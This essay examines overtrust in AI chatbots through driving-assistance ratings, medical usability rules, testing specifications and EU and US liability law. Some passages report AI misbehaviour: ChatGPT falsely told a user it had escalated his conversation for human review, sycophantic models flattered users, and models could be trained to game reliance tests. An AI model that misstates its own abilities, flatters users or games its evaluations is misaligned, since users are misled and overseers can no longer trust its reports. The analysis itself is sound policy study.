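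Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, launched a grading scheme for assisted driving in 2020. It gave each car up to 100 points for how much the system helped and up to 100 for how well it kept the driver engaged, which included whether the system's name and advertising were accurate. Only the lower of these two scores counted. Euro NCAP then added up to 100 points for how well the car protected people when something went wrong, for instance if the driver stopped responding.

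The invented cars below show the effect:

| Car | Help from the system | Driver engagement | Safety backup | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 + 90 = 130 |
| Better steering, same monitoring | 100 | 40 | 90 | 40 + 90 = 130 |
| Same steering, better monitoring | 90 | 75 | 90 | 75 + 90 = 165 |

Better steering would not raise the car's score, because the car already provides more assistance than its driver monitoring can support. If Euro NCAP had averaged the first two scores, better steering would have raised the total by five points, partly making up for the inattention it encouraged. In the first set of results, Tesla's Model 3 received only the second-lowest of four grades because it scored poorly on driver engagement, despite strong scores for assistance and safety backup.

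NHTSA similarly objected to the combination of weak driver monitoring and a permissive system. Euro NCAP's scheme gives carmakers a commercial reason to monitor drivers better, but it grades designs rather than outcomes, so its scores don't show whether it has prevented crashes.

### Use error in medicine

Engineers who design medical devices say "use error" rather than "user error", which implies that the user is to blame. The international standard on usability defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. For example, a nurse who accepts a pump's wrong suggestion has made a use error. Makers must identify such errors in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects them to test important tasks with people like the intended users.

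Makers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and reduce risks in a set order. They should first make the design safer if they can, then add protective measures, and rely on information such as warnings and training only for the risks that remain. By this standard, a permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is the weakest kind of protection, and a company would have to explain why nothing better was feasible.

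US law directly addresses reliance on clinical decision support, software that gives doctors recommendations about patients. Since 2016, such software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions, including that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the FDA connected this condition to automation bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to a computer's suggestion, which it thought more likely when a decision is urgent. The agency's January 2026 revision relaxed its approach to some software, but the FDA can't remove the independent review condition because it is in the statute.

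A weakness of the condition is that doctors may not review the basis for a recommendation even when they can. Most participants in the chatbot experiment with clickable sources never clicked on one. A maker could comply with the law by providing a list of references that busy doctors ignore, much as Tesla drivers passed the car's attention checks by keeping a hand on the wheel.

### From cars to chatbots

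The legal and engineering idea transfers to AI quite easily because it isn't specific to vehicles. If people predictably rely on a product in a way that harms them, and the maker could reasonably have designed it to prevent this, the users' carelessness doesn't excuse the design.

The evidence is much harder to transfer from cars to chatbots. Driving is one task, and a car can measure where the driver is looking. A crash is visible, and investigators can usually establish whether there was a truck in the road. A chatbot user may be planning a funeral or checking a contract, and the software can't observe whether they are thinking about the answer. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the chatbot's answer with.

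Some of NHTSA's methods have equivalents for chatbots. The agency asked how long a hazard had been visible, to separate crashes that an attentive driver would have prevented from those that nobody could have avoided. Researchers could similarly ask how many of the wrong chatbot answers people accept contain an error a careful reader would notice. Kim's team came close to this with Theta's self-contradictory explanations. Participants could have noticed those errors because they were on the screen the whole time, just as drivers could have noticed the trucks that were visible for ten seconds.

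Comparing competitors also works for AI. Sycophancy rates differ widely between models, which shows that a developer whose model has a high rate could have done better, just as other carmakers' systems showed that Tesla could have done better with Autopilot. But sycophancy is only one cause of overtrust, and nobody has comparable figures for how often each product's users accept wrong answers.

The argument for a defect is in one respect stronger for chatbots than for Tesla's Autosteer, because overtrust in them is harder to blame on misuse. Tesla could say that Autosteer was for highways and that drivers who used it elsewhere were misusing it. A company that offers an assistant for almost any question can't easily call a question about medicine or law misuse. Believing a fluent answer is also closer to ordinary use than looking away from the road at 62 miles per hour.

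Lessons from cars apply best where an organisation uses AI for a single task and later learns the right answer. A hospital, for instance, can compare the doses an AI suggested with those its pharmacists approved, count the errors that staff accepted and see whether a new design reduced them. Such an organisation should probably avoid measures that resemble the hands-on-wheel sensor. If clerks have to tick a box confirming that they have checked each recommendation, they will soon tick it every time, and the employer's records won't show whether they checked.

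## What would developers have to do if overtrust were a safety defect?

NHTSA studied several hundred crashes before concluding that Autopilot had a defect. A chatbot developer that treated overtrust as a defect would need to gather most of its evidence before release. It would have to define what counts as overtrust, measure how often it happens, set a maximum rate and hold back any version that exceeds it. After release, it would monitor use, log incidents, correct the product and test it again.

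OpenAI already does much of this for emotional reliance, which includes becoming so attached to a chatbot that real relationships or obligations suffer. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists five steps: define the problem, start measuring it, have outside experts review the definitions, reduce the risk by retraining the model or changing the product, and keep measuring. None of the steps sets a limit at which bad results would stop a release. No leading developer appears to have published a procedure even this complete for users who believe ordinary wrong answers.

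### What to measure

Ibrahim and colleagues review the older measures of reliance, which mostly come from experiments on taking advice, and propose others for chatbots. The table covers the main ones.

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the AI's | The person may have reached the same answer alone |
| Switch fraction | How often people drop their first answer for the AI's | Chatbot users rarely write down a first answer |
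| Weight of advice | How far a person's estimate moves towards the AI's | It needs a numerical answer |
| Edit distance | How much of the AI's text the user changes | A good draft may need no changes |
| Reliance against correctness | How often people accept answers of differing quality | Someone has to know how good each answer was |
| Checking behaviour | Clicks on sources and follow-up questions | People may check somewhere else |
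| Later outcomes | Whether users achieved what they wanted | Luck and other causes also affect the result |

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the AI's answer, divided by the distance between the two. Suppose a homeowner guesses that a boiler repair will cost £200, a chatbot says £400, and she settles on £350. Her weight of advice is (350 − 200)/(400 − 200) = 0.75. If the repair really costs £380, she did well to move that far. If it costs £220, she would have done better to ignore the chatbot, but her weight of advice is still 0.75.

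Plotting reliance against correctness avoids this problem. If people send 80% of a chatbot's error-free letters unchanged and 78% of those with three mistakes, the line is almost flat. They are barely telling good letters from bad ones, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

It is hard to decide what counts as relying on a chatbot's answer. A chatbot may argue for both of two options, or recommend one with reservations. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts the chatbot's argument but chooses the other option has relied on it. For long conversations, they suggest tracking how much users adopt at each turn and comparing their drafts with the final text, both sentence by sentence and overall.

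For open-ended advice, developers would judge reliance by its outcomes. Overreliance here means relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. Underreliance means failing without the model when only relying on it would have worked. A researcher can check the answer to a factual question at once, but checking the outcome of advice or a plan may take days or weeks.

This definition works when there is no agreed right answer, but it also counts bad luck as overreliance. Someone who follows sound interview advice and doesn't get the job would count as having overrelied. Researchers could partly correct for this by adding a comparison group without a chatbot, because bad luck should affect both groups about equally. They would also need that group to estimate underreliance, since nobody can observe what would have happened if someone who ignored the advice had taken it.

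A company can easily record whether users check answers, but it shouldn't use this as the main test. Kim's participants benefited from sources even though most never clicked on one. A company that rewarded clicks could also get more of them by hiding part of the answer behind a link.

### A specification for a health assistant

Health questions are a good place to start because doctors can often agree on which answers are dangerous. Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that answers the public's questions about symptoms and medicines. It could write this specification:

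- The failure is a user acting on a seriously wrong answer, meaning one that a panel of doctors thinks could cause an injury or delay urgent care.
- In the test, 600 members of the public each ask the assistant about ten invented patients. One reply contains a planted error. The other nine are the assistant's own replies, which doctors have checked, to questions it should be able to answer.
- Participants can look things up, as they could at home, before they decide what the patient should do. Afterwards the company tells them which reply was wrong.
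- Overreliance is the share of planted errors that people act on. Underreliance is the share of the other nine replies that they don't act on, and a refusal to answer counts towards it.
- The company accepts at most six serious errors acted on per 10,000 answers, and at most 10% underreliance.

The company also needs to know how often the assistant makes serious errors, which doctors can estimate from a large sample of its answers. The overreliance limit is then

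tolerated errors acted on ÷ serious errors made.

If the assistant makes 20 serious errors per 10,000 answers, the limit is 6/20, or 30%. If a better model makes 10, the limit rises to 60%. A fixed limit would be a mistake because it could block a more accurate assistant that harms fewer users even though they check it less.

The table shows how five invented versions would do.

| Version | Serious errors per 10,000 answers | Overreliance limit | Overreliance | Underreliance | Result |
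|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 30% | 70% | 6% | Blocked |
| Alarming warning on every answer | 20 | 30% | 28% | 35% | Blocked |
| Sources, and hedges on doubtful answers | 20 | 30% | 45% | 8% | Blocked |
| Better model, original design | 10 | 60% | 80% | 4% | Blocked |
| Better model with sources and hedges | 10 | 60% | 50% | 7% | Released |

The version with the alarming warning meets the overreliance limit but fails the underreliance limit, because people also ignore a third of its good advice. Without the underreliance limit, frightening people would be the easiest way to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already pairs two measures like this in another area. It plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would do badly on helpfulness.

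The company should also allow for chance. If 300 of the 600 participants act on the planted error, overreliance is 50%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 54%, entirely below the 60% limit. If 342 act on it, overreliance is 57%, but the interval reaches 61%, so a strict company would block that version or test more people. Requiring the whole interval to be below the limit also discourages small tests, because their intervals are wide.

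Choosing which errors to plant is probably the hardest part. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra for factual mistakes on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. This is a sensible way to find difficult questions, but it relies on errors that users noticed. A test of overreliance also needs errors that users missed and doctors found.

### After release

A company could have doctors look for serious errors the assistant has already made in real conversations, since planting medical errors there would be unethical. It could then ask the affected users what they did, if they have agreed to be asked. It should also give all affected users the right answer, ideally at once. If 140 of 200 users asked had acted on the error, overreliance would be 70%, above the 60% limit, and the company would have to change the version that passed in the laboratory.

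To find those 200 people at a rate of 10 serious errors per 10,000 answers, doctors reading at random would need to read about 200,000 answers. The company would have to use software to pick out suspicious answers for the doctors to read, and they wouldn't see the errors the software missed. OpenAI describes the same difficulty with mental health emergencies, which are so rare that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

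User reports would help, but only if they reach someone who can act on them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that Brooks eventually asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later said that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability.

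Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, he received another generic message, which said that the model can hallucinate, encouraged users to approach it critically and suggested a thumbs-down for bad responses. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because it receives a huge number of messages and many support staff aren't equipped to help someone in crisis. But telling users to be more critical treats the episode as a user's mistake, and a thumbs-down on one response records very little of what happened over a month.

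A useful incident log would record the model version, the wrong answer, what the user did, whether the product indicated any uncertainty, and how many other users received a similar answer. The company would have to make someone responsible for looking for patterns in the log. Before releasing a correction, it would repeat the test with new planted errors, because a model trained on the old errors might pass without having improved at anything else.

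Adler also recommends regularly testing whether a chatbot describes its own abilities honestly. This test would be easy to add to the specification because the company knows what its product can do. Brooks's belief that ChatGPT could file a report was a clear case of overtrust, and a company could have tested for it without a panel of doctors.

### What developers say they want

Developers' published aims are fairly close to what such a specification would require. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the revision, which is built around five values, two of which bear directly on overtrust. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the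 model is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model also shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

In its revised Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) and against the opposite mistake, a model that privately decides what a person really wants. It wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, then leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the new Spec is similar in substance to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases.

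Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it doesn't fully solve overtrust. Suppose a man asks Claude every morning which of his tablets to take, and says on reflection that he is happy with the arrangement. If he is happy because he thinks Claude is never wrong, his endorsement depends on a false belief. To reflect properly, he would need some idea of how often Claude makes mistakes.

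Microsoft advises product teams to give users a realistic picture of what an AI system can do, signal when they should check its output, and make checking easy. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* likewise advises designers to help users calibrate their trust, because people shouldn't trust an AI system completely. Both companies have given designers this kind of advice for years, but neither includes a numerical limit on overtrust that would stop a release.

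### What they measure

OpenAI's first system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, had a section on overreliance. It warned that users might miss mistakes as they grew more comfortable with the model, and that the model's cautious wording could make people trust it more. It advised businesses building on GPT-4 to document the model's limits and to be careful about how they described it. It didn't report how often people accepted wrong answers.

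Recent cards contain many more measurements related to reliance, especially emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 150,000 people for every hundred million users. It also reported three results for an update to GPT-5:

- In real conversations, responses that fell short of its rules on emotional reliance became about 80% less common.
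- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader scored the update as 97% compliant, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5 model.
- On another set of difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o.

The automated scores imply that bad responses fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, while the clinicians found a reduction less than half as large. The comparison isn't exact, because the clinicians compared the update with a different model and reviewed different conversations. But a company that sets a limit should decide in advance whose grades it will use. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

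OpenAI defines its emotional reliance score as a test of whether the model produces content that breaks OpenAI's rules. The score can't show whether a user became less dependent, and it doesn't cover a user who has no attachment to ChatGPT but believes its wrong answer about a tax deadline.

The tests have become more demanding since then. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used simulated users who responded to what the model said, so that a conversation could go wrong gradually. It graded every model message instead of only the last one, and found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. This is a real improvement on testing single replies. Simulated users are less useful for testing overreliance, though, because whether they accept a wrong answer depends on another model's prediction of how people behave.

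The 2023 card addressed the general problem of overtrust but didn't measure it. The newer tests are much more detailed but cover a narrower problem. OpenAI's tests for factual mistakes come closer to the general problem, but they count the model's errors without measuring how often people accept them.

### What can stop a release

A measurement limits a company only if a bad result has consequences. In May 2025, after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to change this, and by the release of GPT-5.1 that November, it had added emotional reliance to its pre-deployment safety review.

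Including a test in the review is different from setting a pass mark. OpenAI gave these emotional reliance scores, where 1 would mean that no response broke its rules:

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Thinking | 0.785 | 0.955 |

The Thinking version improved a great deal, while the Instant version's score fell by 0.007. That drop may be chance, and OpenAI was probably right not to delay a release over it. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a minimum acceptable score, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.785 was a comfortable pass, a narrow pass or a failure it accepted.

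OpenAI sets firmer conditions for other risks. When it found that GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework, it required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also paused any work with the model that didn't comply with its new safeguards. It makes sense that these conditions came first, because cyberattacks can do far more harm at once than a wrong answer about tablets. But OpenAI knows how to make a release depend on a test, so cost or inexperience can't fully explain why it has no similar condition for overreliance.

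### Would the limits mean anything?

The exact limit is arbitrary, since six serious errors per 10,000 answers is barely different from seven. But a company that sets no limit still accepts some number of errors, and hasn't told anyone what it is. At a million health answers a day, the limit in the specification would allow 600 people a day to act on a seriously wrong answer. Many readers will find that far too high, and a stated limit lets them argue with the company about it. Limits can also vary with the risk. OpenAI, for example, already applies stricter rules on emotional reliance to users under 18.

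Limiting the wrong quantity is a bigger problem than setting the limit slightly wrong. Ding and colleagues wanted their trust-monitoring software to respond faster when the stakes were higher, but it didn't. They attribute this to comparing two estimated scores, one for the person's trust and one for the chatbot's trustworthiness. The trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the specific task. About 85% of the weight in the trust score came from whether the person accepted or rejected the chatbot's output, so someone who sensibly accepted a series of right answers would appear more trusting. The researchers conclude that such software should work from the underlying evidence. Developers following that advice would limit how many particular errors people act on, rather than an average trust score.

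Paid participants may also behave differently from real users. Someone deciding for an invented patient has nothing to lose, so they may check less carefully than a parent with a sick child. But they may also be more suspicious than usual, because they know they are in a study and see one serious error in ten answers, when a real user might see one in 500. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so the test is better for comparing two versions than for predicting what happens in people's homes. If its results differ from the follow-up of real users, the company should trust the follow-up more.

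Companies will also train their models to pass tests of overreliance. OpenAI limits this kind of training to the test on HealthBench, its test of health answers, where longer answers can score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points. The version for clinicians deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The deduction lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers, and its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI also tests resistance to misuse partly with attacks from a system it kept out of training. A company could protect a test of overreliance the same way, by having a separate team write the planted errors and keep them from the people who train the model.

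Stopping a company from changing the test itself is harder. OpenAI says its definitions of emotional reliance will evolve and that future results may not be directly comparable with past ones. Improving a definition is reasonable, but a company could also raise its score by narrowing what counts as a failure. Whenever it changes the definition, it should run both the old and new models on both the old and new tests. Because the same company writes the rules, trains the model and grades the answers, outsiders have good reason to ask for an independent check.

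### Products built by someone else

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a developer's model, removes the links to sources to save space, and calls it "Your Online Doctor". The model passed the developer's test, but the result no longer applies, because the sources helped people catch errors and the new name may make them less careful. The developer can fairly say that it didn't design this product.

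A developer still has a good deal of control. According to Newsroom America, the Model Spec lets businesses that build on OpenAI's models direct their applications only within boundaries that OpenAI sets. A developer could use such a boundary to stop deployers from removing signs of doubt from medical answers. It could also publish the conditions under which its model passed the test, and require deployers to retest if they change those conditions.

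Many deployers couldn't afford a test with 600 people. With 100 participants, a result of 50% has a confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%, which is too wide for most decisions. The developer could test a few standard designs itself and let deployers use them without further tests. The pharmacy chain would then need its own study only if it wanted to drop the sources or keep the name.

In return, the developer would need the contract to require the pharmacy chain to report when customers come to the counter with a wrong dose on their phones, because pharmacists see these cases and the developer doesn't. The developer could then check whether other deployers' customers received the same answer.

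## What could regulators and courts do?

Suppose a woman inherits a flat from her aunt, sells it at a profit and asks a chatbot whether she owes tax. The chatbot tells her plainly that she doesn't. It gives no source, and a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen says it can make mistakes. She leaves the profit off her tax return, and two years later the tax office demands €8,000 in tax and €2,000 in penalties and interest. She owed the €8,000 anyway, so the wrong answer cost her €2,000.

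Most chatbot lawsuits and new chatbot laws are about children, suicide or violence. This woman is an adult who believed an ordinary wrong answer, so her case is a good test of how broadly the law applies.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

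High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission estimated that they make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. A system doesn't become high-risk because its design encourages overreliance, so a general chatbot that answers a tax question almost certainly falls outside Article 14. Even the parking-permit assistant in the earlier example might fall outside it, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions tools for assessing permit applications when it discusses systems that aren't high-risk.

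The same amendments delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that Article 14 will achieve much even then. It puts the duty on the provider, but automation bias also depends on workload and training, which the deployer controls. A provider may also decide that a notice about automation bias is enough, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it shouldn't be, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. A provider could instead protect itself by making the system express doubt about everything, and the deployer would bear the losses when its staff rejected good recommendations.

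A breach would also be hard to prove. In an example they discuss, a provider promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the recruiter approves the list. She may have overrelied on the software, or she may have noticed the gap and judged the list fair anyway. Courts couldn't tell which from one decision, so they would probably need experts to look for patterns, such as time stamps showing that she approved every list within seconds.

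Other parts of the Act do cover general chatbots, but they address different problems:

- Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A confident mistake isn't obviously a technique, and €2,000 may not be significant harm.
- Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The woman knew that already, and in Cheng's experiment an AI label didn't make a reply less persuasive.
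- The duty to promote AI literacy covers people who operate AI for a company, not the public. The 2026 amendments also weakened it, so that companies have to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Overreliance isn't one of the four, though a developer could add it to its own list. It could cause a large problem without anyone being manipulated, for example if a million people filed slightly wrong tax returns because they trusted an AI's answers.

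### Europe's new product liability rules

Product liability law is more promising because it covers ordinary consumer products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It can also cover an older chatbot if its maker substantially changes it through an update after that date.

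The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it.

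The recitals (explanatory notes) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) apply well to overtrust. They count some kinds of misuse as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Someone who stops checking a chatbot after 49 good answers is behaving similarly. The recitals also state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Nor can it exclude liability in its terms of service.

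The Directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include internal tests of how often users accept wrong answers. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely. A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have been publishing on overreliance since the 1990s.

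These rules would also apply to the pharmacy chain that removed the sources and called its assistant "Your Online Doctor". The chain becomes a manufacturer by putting its own name on the product. The developer may be liable too if its model was defective, but not if it can prove that the defect came from the chain's design.

The woman still couldn't claim her €2,000 under the Directive, because it doesn't cover financial loss on its own. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of non-professional data. If the chatbot had told her the wrong dose of a medicine and she had ended up in hospital, she could have claimed for her injury and lost wages.

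Even then, the company could argue that the answer was information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a severe skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. But a chatbot produces the answer itself rather than printing advice someone else has written, and its design affects whether a doubtful answer comes with a hedge. The Directive doesn't settle which argument should win.

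### Defective design in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so it varies. An influential summary by the American Law Institute, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or allow either test. A company can also be liable for failing to warn, if a reasonable warning would have reduced the risk. But a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the company could reasonably have improved.

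Alternative chatbot designs are easy to suggest. For example, a chatbot could provide sources or hedge doubtful answers. Kim's experiment with sources would be useful evidence, but the company could reply that the experiment used unusually hard questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

Before a jury could consider any of this, a court would have to accept that a chatbot is a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of a product, "tangible personal property". Two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. In their case, a federal appeals court held in 1991 that the ideas in a book aren't a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot's answer about mushrooms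 resembles a page from the encyclopedia, but people may use chatbots more as technical tools, the way pilots use charts.

In the first major test, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

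Overtrust claims could fit the distinction between content and design quite well. The sentence "you owe no tax" is content, while training a model in a way that penalises hedging, or leaving out sources, is a design choice.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide also allege defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that he misused ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many similar suits are now proceeding as one coordinated group in California. No court appears to have reached a final judgment on whether a chatbot's design was defective.

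In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. It also argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

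Overtrust is more central to another suit. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who depended on anti-seizure medication. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her dose and that she died. If the allegations are true, she followed bad advice and wasn't attached to the chatbot or planning to harm herself or anyone else.

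### The tax case in both systems

| Question | EU product liability | US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Yes | Disputed |
| Does a wrong answer count, or is it only information? | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| What makes the design defective? | It lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect | Usually, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk |
| Does the general disclaimer protect the company? | It can't cure a defect | It may answer a failure-to-warn claim, but doesn't excuse a defective design |
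| Can the woman recover the penalties and interest? | No, the loss is purely financial | Usually not, for the same reason |

The woman loses on the last question in both systems, however badly the company designed the chatbot. This is a large gap, because much of the harm from ordinary overtrust is financial, such as losses from a missed deadline or a bad contract.

She could instead sue for negligent misrepresentation, which can cover financial loss. In the best-known chatbot case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, although another page of the airline's website said he couldn't. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why he should have known to check one part of the website against another.

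Moffatt had asked a company about its own policy, whereas the woman asked a general chatbot about the law. She would have to persuade a court that she was justified in relying on the chatbot's answer, and the company that runs the chatbot would point to the disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

Consumer protection law may suit her case better, especially if the company advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of tax advice. EU law entitles consumers to compensation for misleading commercial practices. In the United States, state attorneys general can sue over misleading claims without first proving what each user lost.

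Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state sought an order stopping ChatGPT's development (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*), filing the request in Highlands County (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Calvert (2026, *Why Regulate Chatbots?*) thinks the suit could give other plaintiffs a model to follow.

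Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also dispute the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and that their examples of harm include poor tax advice. This is the closest any of these government suits comes to addressing ordinary overtrust. Even if the states win on this point, OpenAI could comply by changing its advertising without changing the chatbot.

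The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The study could produce useful evidence about engagement, but it focuses on children and companionship, not wrong answers. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations.

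### What is a disclaimer worth in court?

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the answer and soon found that it was false, so the ruling made sense in this case. But it would be a poor precedent for cases where someone believed an answer and acted on it.

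In most claims that depend on reasonable reliance, a disclaimer helps the company even if it doesn't change what users do. Given evidence that such warnings fail, like the randomised trial mentioned earlier, a court could ask how many people notice a warning and check more carefully because of it. To answer, a company would need to have tested its warning rather than just copied a competitor's.

People ignore most warnings, but Okamura and Yamada's well-timed message did change people's choices. Courts could reasonably treat a warning like that as part of a safe design, and give much less weight to a permanent warning at the bottom of the screen.

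### Would a better design have saved this user?

Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. In American civil cases, the claimant usually has to show that the defect more likely than not caused her harm. Suppose a share *a* of users accept a wrong answer under the existing design, and a smaller share *b* would accept it under a better one. If the better design never makes anyone accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected, the chance that it would have saved a particular victim is

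(*a* − *b*)/*a*.

This is more than one half only if the better design cuts acceptance by more than half. The table applies the formula to three experiments described earlier.

| Better design | Existing acceptance | Acceptance with the better design | Chance of saving a given victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78.2% | 68.2% | 13% |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% | 48% | 25% |
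| A message after a risky choice (Okamura and Yamada) | 78% | 37% | 53% |

(In the last row, acceptance means leaving an inspection to the drone during the storm.)

If 1,000 people lost money after a company left out sources, including them might have prevented only about 130 of those losses. Each person would probably have made the same mistake anyway, so on this evidence alone all 1,000 could lose in court. A design can therefore be worth having even if no single victim can prove that it would have helped them.

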